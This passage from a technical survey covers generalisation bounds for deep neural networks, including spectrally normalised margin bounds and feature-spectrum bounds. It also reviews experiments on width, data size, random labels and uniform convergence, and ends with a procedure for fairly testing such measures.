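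Suppose instead that each of these layers has ten singular values equal to 1 and 990 equal to $10^{-6}$, and that $LBP/\gamma=100$. The last column below is one layer's term in the sum.

| p | Soft rank | Factor from the spectral product | Term for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 million |
| 0.35 | 17.9 | 3.9 | 280,000 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 10.0 | 100 | 28 million |

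The best intermediate p gives a term about seven times smaller than exact rank does. But each layer has only a million weights, so this improves on counting them by a factor of 3.5, even though 99% of the singular values are negligible. At p = 2 the formula doesn't reduce to the 2017 bound, because it always depends somewhat on width.

A second theorem uses the Lipschitz augmentation of Wei and Ma to replace part of the spectral-norm product with feature norms measured on the training set. In the term for layer i, the larger of 1 and the maximum feature norm replaces the input norm and the spectral norms of the earlier layers. The term still includes the spectral norms of layer i and the later layers.

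Ledent and colleagues tested the bounds on MNIST with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. They encouraged low rank by putting four linear layers before each nonlinear one and by using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy above 90%. With constants and logarithms left out, their bounds grew more slowly with width than the earlier bounds in the comparison, while the actual generalisation gap stayed roughly constant. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the best p was often 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected ones. They acknowledge that the bounds remain vacuous for large networks.

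They also point out that research on trained networks mostly finds low rank in the features, while their theorem needs it in the weights. If the training features entering a layer lie in an r-dimensional subspace, a matrix of rank at most r can replace the layer's weight matrix without changing the outputs on the training set. But the replacement may behave differently on new examples, so the theorem cannot simply use the replacement's rank for the original network.

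### A separate complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove bounds that use the spectrum of the features directly. They do this by giving each network its own complexity, so other networks in the class with large features no longer raise the bound for the trained one. Equation A.3 in the 2017 proof takes a supremum over the class, so it could not give each network its own complexity.

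Fix a probability distribution π over networks before seeing the data, as in PAC-Bayes. The pointwise dimension of a network f at scale ε is

$$\ln\frac1{\pi(\text{all networks within distance }\varepsilon\text{ of }f)}.$$

If π puts equal weight on the N points of a cover, this is at most ln N for every network. It can be much smaller for a network with many near neighbours. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap of every network is at most a constant times

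$$\min_\varepsilon\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\text{pointwise dimension at scale }\varepsilon}{n}}\right),$$

plus a confidence term. As with Dudley's integral, a version with many scales can give a faster rate.

To apply this to a network with weights $A_i$ and features $G_i$, Li and Xu need to know how far its outputs move when the weights change to $A_i'$. They change one layer at a time, in an order that keeps the original features in the formula. For two linear layers,

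$$A_2'A_1'-A_2A_1=A_2'(A_1'-A_1)+(A_2'-A_2)A_1.$$

The change in the second layer multiplies the original first layer. The same argument for L layers gives

$$\|G_L'-G_L\|_F^2\;\le\;L\sum_{i=1}^LM_i^2\,\big\|G_{i-1}(A_i'-A_i)^\top\big\|_F^2,$$

where $M_i$ is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change in layer i's output, for any weights in the neighbourhood. The inequality is exact about scale: it does not treat the network as linear near the trained weights.

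A weight change now matters only to the extent that the features $G_{i-1}$ point along it. The neighbourhood of the trained network therefore contains an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with large eigenvalues and wide in the others. The logarithm of its volume leads to the effective dimension. If R limits the size of the weights,

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac12\sum_{k:\,\lambda_kR^2\ge n\varepsilon^2/2}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

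which is the earlier sum $D_\tau$ with $\tau=n\varepsilon^2/(2R^2)$.

Each of the $w_i$ output units in layer i has its own weight vector, so this part costs $w_i\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}$. There is a second cost because π cannot depend on which directions the trained features occupy. Li and Xu spread π over all possible subspaces. Specifying r directions in a space of dimension $w_{i-1}$ takes roughly $r\,w_{i-1}$ numbers, and the resulting cost is about $w_{i-1}\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Together these give their informal bound (1.2):

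$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^L(w_i+w_{i-1})\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}\big(G_{i-1}^\top G_{i-1}\big)}.$$

It resembles the low-rank bound at p = 0, with the dimension of the features in place of the rank of the weights and without the extra factor L.

The informal version omits the factors $LM_i^2$, which multiply the eigenvalues before the comparison with the threshold. The effect of these factors depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, though Li and Xu describe it as logarithmic. Suppose the factors multiply every eigenvalue by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a factor of $e$, only ten more directions cross the threshold. If the eigenvalues fall like $1/k^2$, the number of directions above the threshold grows 148-fold, up to the layer's width.

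### Recovering the norm bounds

Replacing each logarithm by its argument, using $\ln x\le x$, turns the effective dimension into an average feature norm:

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}\;\le\;\frac{4R^2}{n\varepsilon^2}\sum_k\lambda_k=\frac{4R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\|G\|_F^2}n.$$

The last fraction is the mean squared feature length, the same quantity that appears in equation A.3. A second replacement bounds the feature norm by the spectral norms of the earlier layers, as in A.4, and $M_i$ by those of the later layers. The result is a spectral-norm bound, equation (4.8) of the paper:

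$$\widetilde O\left(\frac{\beta\,\|A\|_F}{n}\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+n\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}\;\sqrt{L\sum_i(w_i+w_{i-1})\prod_{j\ne i}\|A_j\|_\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\|A\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of all the weights together, and β is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The derivation shows that a spectral-norm bound discards first the spectrum of the features and then their actual size.

However, Li and Xu note that the 2017 bound improves on Equation (4.8) by using (2,1) norms. For ten layers of width 1,000, each with a weight matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1, the factor multiplying $\|X\|_F/n$ is about 2,000β in (4.8), while the corresponding $R_{\mathcal A}$ in the 2017 bound is 31.6. Being tighter than (4.8) therefore does not make the new bound tighter than the 2017 bound for every network.

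Li and Xu show that the gain over (4.8) can be exponential. Their example has one layer with a single weight equal to 1, no nonlinearity, and an input that always equals $e^t$. With $n=e^{4t}$ examples, the new bound is of order $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$ and the spectral-norm bound is of order $e^{-t}$. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.0001 and 0.007 at $t=5$.

The difference between the bounds is called "exponential" largely because the input is written as $e^t$. For an input of length b, the bounds are of order $\sqrt{\ln b}/\sqrt n$ and $b/\sqrt n$, so their ratio is nearly proportional to b. The advantage comes from putting the scale inside a logarithm, which parameter counting also does, and not from low-dimensional features, since the example has only one feature direction.

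### What must be known about new examples

Li and Xu prove two versions of the theorem. In the first, the matrix $G_i^\top G_i$ gains an extra term,

$$G_i^\top G_i+n\,\mathbb E\big[g_i(x)g_i(x)^\top\big],$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the trained network's feature vector for a new example x. This version needs no assumption that training and new features have similar spectra. It requires only that the expectation is finite and that the limits $M_i$ hold for new examples as well as for the training set. But nobody can calculate the expectation from the training set. One could estimate it from held-out data, though the same data would give a much tighter guarantee as an ordinary test set.

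The second version uses only the observed spectrum but assumes what Li and Xu call a subspace isomorphism. A direction is active if its eigenvalue on the training set is above the threshold. Under this assumption, the features of new examples are larger than those of the training examples by at most a constant factor along active directions. In the remaining directions, the total squared size of the new examples' features, scaled to n examples, is at most a constant times the threshold.

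This condition must hold at every layer and scale and for all weights within the norm limit. It would fail if some permitted network had a unit that stayed at zero on every training example but was often large on new ones. Nobody has verified the condition for realistic networks, and Li and Xu present it as an open problem, so a value calculated from the training features alone is not yet a guarantee.

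### The measured values

Li and Xu trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven shared a single width between 64 and 4,096. Li and Xu's measure, the Riemannian dimension, is essentially the sum inside the informal bound before division by n, with the factors $LM_i^2$ restored.

| Width | Actual gap | 2017 bound, as reported | Weights | Riemannian dimension | Square root of dimension / n |
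|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0205 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 32.7 |
| 128 | 0.0187 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 million | 61.0 million | 31.9 |
| 256 | 0.0191 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.7 million | 55.9 million | 30.5 |
| 512 | 0.0186 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 29.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.0215 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 14.2 million | 52.7 million | 29.6 |
| 2,048 | 0.0160 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 35.2 million | 49.7 million | 28.8 |
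| 4,096 | 0.0210 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 115 million | 48.0 million | 28.3 |

The columns are on different scales. The last column converts the Riemannian dimension to the scale of the gap by dividing it by n = 60,000 and taking the square root. For the 2017 bound, Li and Xu state only that they used "margin normalization", so it is unclear whether their figures include the division by $\sqrt n$. If they don't, dividing by $\sqrt n$ would still leave values above $10^{12}$.

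The new measure is therefore also vacuous. Even with every constant set to 1 and the term ε left out, it gives a bound of about 30, while the actual gap is about 0.02. It is far closer to the actual gap than the 2017 bound, but at widths up to 2,048 the Riemannian dimension is larger than the number of weights.

Its fall with width is the more interesting result, since parameter counts and the 2017 bound are both much higher at the largest width than at the smallest. The later layers partly explain this fall. At width 64, the features of the last six hidden layers have effective ranks between 13 and 23. At width 4,096 the range is 12 to 22, so these layers use about the same number of directions despite having 64 times as many units.

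But the total number of directions, weighted by layer widths, rises from 14.8 million at width 64 to 17.7 million at width 4,096. This total is the sum of each layer's effective rank times $w_i+w_{i-1}$. The Riemannian dimension falls because the average logarithm drops from about 8.7 to 5.4. The eigenvalues have become smaller relative to the threshold, either because the network changed or because the scale ε became coarser.

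Li and Xu chose ε separately for each network to minimise the whole bound, but their tables do not give the values. A larger ε lowers the dimension and raises the other term of the bound, so a smaller dimension does not imply a smaller bound.

The actual gap has no clear trend with width either. Across the seven networks, its rank correlation is −0.07 with the Riemannian dimension and 0.29 with the 2017 bound. Seven networks are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

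Li and Xu also trained residual networks of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, the gap fell from 0.075 to 0.058 and the Riemannian dimension fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, which lowered the bound from about 13 to about 7. The rank correlation between the dimension and the gap is 0.89, but ranking the networks by depth alone, with the deepest predicted to have the smallest gap, gives 0.94.

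Two details make the CIFAR-10 figures hard to interpret. To save memory, Li and Xu used a random projection to compress each feature matrix to at most one eighth of its dimension. Every effective rank they list for the 20-layer network equals this limit, such as 2,048 out of 16,384, so the true ranks may be up to eight times higher. They also list the effective rank of the input images as 384 out of 3,072 for the 20-layer network but 0 for the 110-layer network. Both networks received the same images, so this difference reflects a higher threshold, not compression by the network.

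The calculation also replaces $M_i$ with the product of the later layers' spectral norms. Measured features replace the worst case that A.4 assumes for earlier layers, but the worst case for later layers remains inside the logarithm. Li and Xu expect software that computes local Lipschitz constants to give smaller values.

### Spectra of gradients

A similar count of directions appears in work on optimisers. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, hold the weights fixed at one moment in training and consider the set U of updates that an optimiser could make next. For a batch of m examples, let $\xi_i$ be the difference between the gradient on example i and the expected gradient. Their algorithmically adjusted directional Rademacher complexity is

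$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{u\in U}\Big|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^ms_i\,\langle\xi_i,u\rangle\Big|,$$

with random signs $s_i$ as before. It limits how much random sampling can mislead the optimiser about the progress that an update will make, and this leads to a lower bound on the decrease in loss from one step.

If all updates have length at most 1 and the gradient noise has variance at most v along each of them, the complexity is at most

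$$\sqrt{\frac{2v}m\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+v}},$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the noise covariance. Like the effective dimension, the sum counts large eigenvalues almost fully and small ones hardly at all. For the lists (97, 1, 1, 1) and (25, 25, 25, 25) with v = 4, it is 1.6 and 3.4.

The result concerns one training step from fixed weights on a freshly drawn batch, and does not bound the test error of a trained network. When training reuses a fixed data set, the loss in the theorem is the average over that data set. Rana and colleagues therefore provide a way to compare optimisers such as SGD and Adam, but their result does not replace the spectral product or the (2,1) correction.

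## Testing whether the bound tracks generalisation

A generalisation bound is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it. Experiments can show whether it explains anything, and there are three separate things to check:

- whether the bound is below 1;
- whether it ranks networks correctly, so that a smaller bound goes with a smaller generalisation gap;
- whether it moves in the right direction, and at about the right rate, when the amount of data, the width or the training method changes.

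Passing one of these tests implies little about the others. A bound of 0.99 for every network is not vacuous, but it can't be used to rank them. A bound equal to a million times the gap would rank every network correctly but be too large to guarantee anything. The 2017 bound is vacuous, with a complexity term of about 10,200 in the worked case, so most of the experiments concern ranking and trends.

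### The 2017 experiments

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They switched off weight decay, batch normalisation and all other regularisation, and used plain SGD with a step size of 0.01. They kept every setting the same across experiments, so differences between their networks are unlikely to come from tuning.

They compared whole distributions of normalised margins, which are margins divided by $R_{\mathcal A}\|X\|_F/n$. If F(t) is the fraction of training examples with a normalised margin of at most t, the bound without constants and logarithms is

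$$F(t)+\frac1t.$$

One can choose any t after training. A network whose distribution lies entirely to the right of another's therefore has the smaller bound.

On CIFAR-10, the distribution of normalised margins for random labels lies to the left of the one for true labels, although the raw margins look alike. The distribution for MNIST, an easy data set, lies far to the right of both. With random labels, the MNIST distribution lies slightly to the left of the one for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

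Judged by normalised margins, CIFAR-100 with its true labels looks about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues point to the high test error on CIFAR-100, which makes a similar bound reasonable. But it also means that normalised margins hardly distinguish a difficult task from one where generalisation is impossible.

During training, the product of the spectral norms also correlated closely with the generalisation gap, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The distributions of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights did not. Weight decay did not visibly change these distributions, which fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that regularisation improves test error only slightly.

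These plots use the sum of absolute entries in $R_{\mathcal A}$, and other norms gave almost the same results. The experiments therefore support combining spectral norms with margins, but give no reason to prefer one correction to another.

The results are good evidence that the normalised margin changes with the difficulty of the labels. They are much weaker evidence about trends, because the comparisons keep the architecture and optimiser fixed and do not systematically vary the width or the number of examples.

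### Wider networks

Widening a network often leaves the test error unchanged or lowers it, but tends to increase the 2017 bound. In 2018 Neyshabur and colleagues reported this pattern for networks with one hidden layer. Li and Xu's MNIST measurements, described in the previous section, show a similar pattern for deeper networks.

Part of this growth is present before training starts. For a random square matrix of width W, the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm is about W/2. If the reference matrices are set to zero, doubling the width of an untrained network therefore doubles the correction in $R_{\mathcal A}$.

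Using the initial weights as references removes this part. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) found that the distance of the weights from zero grows like $\sqrt W$, while their distance from initialisation does not grow with width and can shrink. But these are Euclidean distances, and the (2,1) distance from initialisation can still grow with width.

The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that limiting the norms removes width from the statistical bound for ReLU regression but leaves a factor for depth. However, this result assumes fixed norm limits, and the norms of trained networks can grow with width.

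For shallow networks, the growth with width comes from the choice of norm and can be avoided. When Lei and Xie compared the dominant terms of several bounds on MNIST, their path norm, which measures each unit's distance from its initial weights, stayed much smaller than the others and was less sensitive to width.

### More training data

Test error usually falls as the training set size n grows, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall too. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that the 2017 bound can instead rise with n.

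The experiment used fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on MNIST by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. Each run stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the training term in the bound is then at most 0.01 for every training set size n, so any trend in the bound as n grows comes from the complexity term.

| Quantity | Growth with n | Factor for ten times the data |
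|---|---|---|
| Distance of weights from initialisation | at least $n^{0.4}$ | 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | 10 |
| 2017 bound and PAC-Bayes bound | at least $n^{0.68}$ | 4.8 |
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 0.37 |

If the five spectral norms grow equally, each grows like $n^{0.2}$, so the distance from initialisation relative to the spectral norm grows like $n^{0.4-0.2}=n^{0.2}$. Multiplying this by the product of the spectral norms, which grows like $n$, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives $n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate. With a fixed architecture, the parameter-counting bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so it at least changes in the right direction.

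Several obvious changes did not remove the growth with n. The bounds still grew with n at larger values of γ, and the distance from initialisation still increased with a squared loss. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples, to see whether SGD stays within a small region around some better reference point than the initialisation. The distance between the two trained networks also grew with n.

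The bounds tracked generalisation better with larger batches, so the measured rates depend on batch size. But networks trained on one example at a time also generalised better with more data, even though their bounds increased.

### Whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation at all

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof, uniform convergence. It bounds the largest difference between training and test error over a set of classifiers, so that the bound covers whichever one training returns. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity or covering numbers work this way. Limiting the norms shrinks the set by excluding classifiers that training never finds. Nagarajan and Kolter construct problems in which even the smallest possible set, containing only the classifiers that training does find, gives a nearly vacuous bound.

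A linear example shows how this can happen. Each label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each input has one signal coordinate equal to $2y/\sqrt n$ and $D=1{,}000\,n$ coordinates of independent normal noise whose squares sum to about 32. One gradient step from zero gives the weights $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$.

On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong about 4 times in 100,000. For a training example, w contains a copy of that example's noise, which raises the margin to about 36.

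Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a second sample that is exactly as likely as the first, because the noise is symmetric. Each example's own noise now subtracts 32 from its margin, and w misclassifies every example in the second sample. So for almost every sample, the set contains a classifier with an error of 100% on that sample and close to 0% on new data. A two-sided bound, which limits the difference between these errors in both directions, must allow for a difference of nearly 1.

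The linear margin bound is vacuous here too. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the root-mean-square input norm is about 5.66 and the training margins are about 36. The complexity term is therefore

$$\frac{2\,\|w\|\,\|X\|_F}{\gamma n}\approx\frac{2\times6\times5.66}{36}\approx1.9$$

for every n. The norm of w grows exactly fast enough to cancel the benefit of more data, much as the norms did in the MNIST experiments. Choosing another γ does not bring the bound below 1.

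### What the argument does not rule out

A useful guarantee only needs to show that the test error is not much higher than the training error. In the example, the classifier does badly on the reversed sample and well on new data, so the gap is harmless. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) notes that no such result is possible for one-sided convergence. If every classifier in the set has a test error of at most ε, no test error can exceed the corresponding training error by more than ε. This argument does not prove generalisation, because it assumes the low test error that one wants to establish.

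One-sided convergence can also fail in other problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a conjecture about a linear regression problem in which learning succeeds. They consider all predictors whose norm is no larger than that of the smallest-norm predictor that fits the data exactly. As the problem gets larger, the maximum amount by which expected squared error exceeds training error in this class grows without limit. This is a more serious difficulty for norm-based bounds, because they define their class by limiting the norm.

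Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, is another exception. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), acknowledges that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent uses it. The constructed problems also differ from image classification. In the linear example above, the signal gets weaker and the number of noise coordinates increases as n grows. The example shows that uniform convergence can fail, but doesn't establish whether it fails for AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

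The argument is also consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in binary classification. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, the theorem still allows a particular algorithm to generalise on a particular distribution for other reasons. Learnability is much stricter because it requires success on every distribution.

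### Large comparisons of measures

Almost any measure can look good when tested on only a few selected networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) therefore trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 measures, some of which failed in surprising ways. Without systematic variation, settings can change together. For example, if the wider networks in a collection also happen to use a better learning rate, any measure that falls with width will seem to predict generalisation.

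Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averaging over such a collection can still hide a measure's failures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), they measured how often each of 24 measures predicts the wrong direction of change, separately for each environment, such as a change in one setting on one data set. They used 1,600,000 ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment.

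Average accuracy can hide a measure's failures in particular environments. A measure that is always right in 95 of 100 environments and always wrong in the other five has an average accuracy of 95%, but it is still a poor explanation of generalisation if one of those five is an increase in the amount of data. The results were better on SVHN alone, where some measures were quite robust in 90% of environments.

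Norms can explain generalisation better when combined with another quantity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) pairs them with sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Sharpness and the weight norm together explained 95% of the variation in generalisation for a WideResNet trained with SGD. Sharpness and a norm of the network's function explained only 32% for a WideResNet without batch normalisation. Path norms and spectral norms were less consistent across settings.

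### Networks trained to a chosen normalised margin

Correlations do not establish whether a large normalised margin causes good generalisation. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by setting the margin directly. They scaled all inputs to the same length and used a squared loss that pushes every training margin towards a target α. In the experiments with weight constraints, they also reset the Frobenius norm of each layer after every update.

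In their first experiment, they trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images without constraining the weights, using a target of 1 for true labels and 10 for random ones. The spectrally normalised margins were larger for true labels, as in 2017. When they constrained the weights and raised the target for random labels to 100, the margins were larger for random labels.

In another experiment, two networks were trained on the same 500 correctly labelled images, but one was also trained to fit 1,000 images with random labels. Their Frobenius-normalised margins on the correctly labelled images were very similar.

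| Comparison | Test accuracies | Larger normalised margins |
|---|---|---|
| True or random labels, weights free | 81% and 8.3% | true labels |
| True or random labels, weights constrained | 81% and 10% | random labels |
| 500 images alone or with 1,000 random labels | 81% and 35% | about equal |

The second row limits how small a bound can be if it depends on the network only through its spectrally normalised margins. As in the earlier random-label check, a valid bound for the network trained on random labels must almost always be at least 0.9. If all the margins of the network trained on true labels are smaller, its bound must be at least as large, although its actual error is 19%. Better constants cannot change this, because both networks have the same architecture and the same n.

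In more ordinary training, however, larger normalised margins generally gave better test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and varied the scale of the initial weights, the target margin, or the Frobenius-normalised margin itself. The three test-accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the normalised target margin.

They reconcile the two findings with a model of very wide networks, in which the weights are drawn at random with scale σ in each of L layers, and only functions whose training outputs equal γ times the labels are kept. The outputs on a new example are then normally distributed with mean $\gamma C_1$ and variance $\sigma^{2L}C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on γ or σ. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma^L$ acts as a normalised margin. When it is small, the random variation is large relative to the mean and predictions are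 poor. When it is large, a typical function predicts well, although some functions with the same margin predict badly.

The model also implies that averaging many small-margin networks should help as much as enlarging the margin of one, since averaging m draws divides the variance by m. Farhang and colleagues confirmed this for networks that separate even from odd digits. The normalised margin therefore seems informative about typical networks, while the 2017 theorem must hold even for the worst one.

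### Margins that improve while test error rises

In 1999 Leo Breiman found a similar problem in boosting. He designed an algorithm that achieved larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set, but its test error was higher. In *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018) reproduced the effect in five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted.

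In a network with 50 channels and 92,610 weights, the test error started to rise after about 10 epochs. The small normalised margins kept improving, but the large ones began to shrink at about the same time. One could therefore have used the training margins alone to choose a good time to stop training, for example by tracking the fraction of examples with a normalised margin of at most 9.8.

For the network with 400 channels and about 5.8 million weights, the test error followed a similar path, but all the margins kept improving and so did not track it. Zhu and colleagues explain that a small network has to sacrifice some large margins to fit difficult examples, whereas a large network can fit them while also increasing the large margins. The measure thus works when the network's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the data, and fails for the overparameterised networks whose generalisation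 most needs explaining.

The normalisation divides by the spectral product and leaves out the (2,1) correction. The experiment therefore tests only the main factor in $R_{\mathcal A}$, and the complete measure might behave differently.

### Small changes in training

Changing the optimiser or learning rate often has little effect on test error, so it should have little effect on a measure that explains test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if it fails this test. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. Unlike the product of spectral norms, the standard path norm does not depend on how a network divides its scale among individual units.

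When ResNet-50 was trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely changed between these settings.

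The path-norm measure also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It slowly declined with SGD, but with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 it rose from about 0.01 to 1. Dividing by the margin did not remove this drift. This is indirect evidence about the 2017 bound, which does not use the path norm, but it shows that margin normalisation does not always stabilise a norm as well as it did for AlexNet.

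A standard PAC-Bayes measure changed little with the optimiser but had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so stability alone is not enough. Zhang and Louis got better results from a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. This bound was non-vacuous, ranked the three data sets correctly and captured the effect of extra data. But it does not account for the optimiser, and its Gaussian-process approximation cannot represent feature learning.

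### Whether small norms explain anything

The September 2026 paper by Ebtekar and colleagues questions the usual interpretation of norm-based bounds, in which small-norm functions are easy to learn and large-norm functions are hard. Take any class H and add the same fixed function f to every member. The Rademacher complexity does not change:

$$\mathbb E_s\sup_{h\in H}\sum_is_i\big(h(x_i)+f(x_i)\big)=\mathbb E_s\sup_{h\in H}\sum_is_ih(x_i),$$

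because $\sum_is_if(x_i)$ is the same for every h and averages to zero over the signs.

For linear functions, this means that only the radius of the set of weight vectors matters. Let $w_0$ be a fixed vector of length 1,000, and consider all vectors within distance 1 of it. These vectors all have norm at least 999, but the class has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as the set of vectors with norm at most 1. The norm appears in the usual proof only because the proof uses distances from zero.

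The reference matrices in the 2017 theorem recentre the (2,1) correction but not the spectral product. One cannot simply recentre the spectral product as well, because changing a network's weights is different from adding a fixed function to its output. Magen and Shamir construct an example where such recentring fails badly.

The objection leaves norm-based bounds mathematically valid but narrows what they explain. If training finds a good fit inside a small set of networks fixed in advance, the generalisation gap must be small. The theory does not explain why a small set centred on zero, or on the initial weights, should contain a good classifier of photographs. That depends on how well the architecture suits the data. Fitting random labels, for example, requires larger norms relative to the margins.

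Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs, given the information already available, is a better foundation. Favouring small norms may amount to the same preference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) studies looped networks with fixed-precision weights, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It proves that the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function grows like K/log K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

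A counting argument makes half of this plausible. With fixed precision, every nonzero weight has a minimum size, so a small total norm means few nonzero weights. Listing N weights and their positions takes about N log N bits, so a function whose shortest program is long needs many weights. The result concerns the total size of the weights in a special kind of network, so it does not directly support the spectral product. It also doesn't show whether ordinary training finds the network with the smallest norm.

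### A procedure for a fair test

These experiments suggest the following steps for testing the 2017 bound or any similar measure.

1. Before training, fix the formula, the reference matrices and the rule for choosing γ. Merge batch normalisation into the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of the weights, two training schedules can give identical predictions at every step while the norms differ by orders of magnitude.
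2. Calculate the bound with all its constants, for true and for random labels, and report the value even if it is far above 1.
3. Stop every run at the same point, such as when 99% of training examples reach a fixed margin. Otherwise differences in training time can look like differences in complexity.
4. Change one setting at a time, with several random seeds: the number of examples, width, depth, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and share of random labels.
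5. Compare rates as well as directions. If the gap falls like $n^{-0.43}$, a bound that falls like $n^{-0.05}$ has the right sign but misses most of the effect.
6. Report the worst environment next to the average, and compare the measure with a trivial predictor such as depth, which ranked Li and Xu's residual networks better than their own measure did.
7. Try to make the measure fail by training a network with random labels to have the best possible score. If it scores better than a network that generalises, the measure may still describe ordinary training, but no valid bound based on that score alone can give the better network a useful guarantee.
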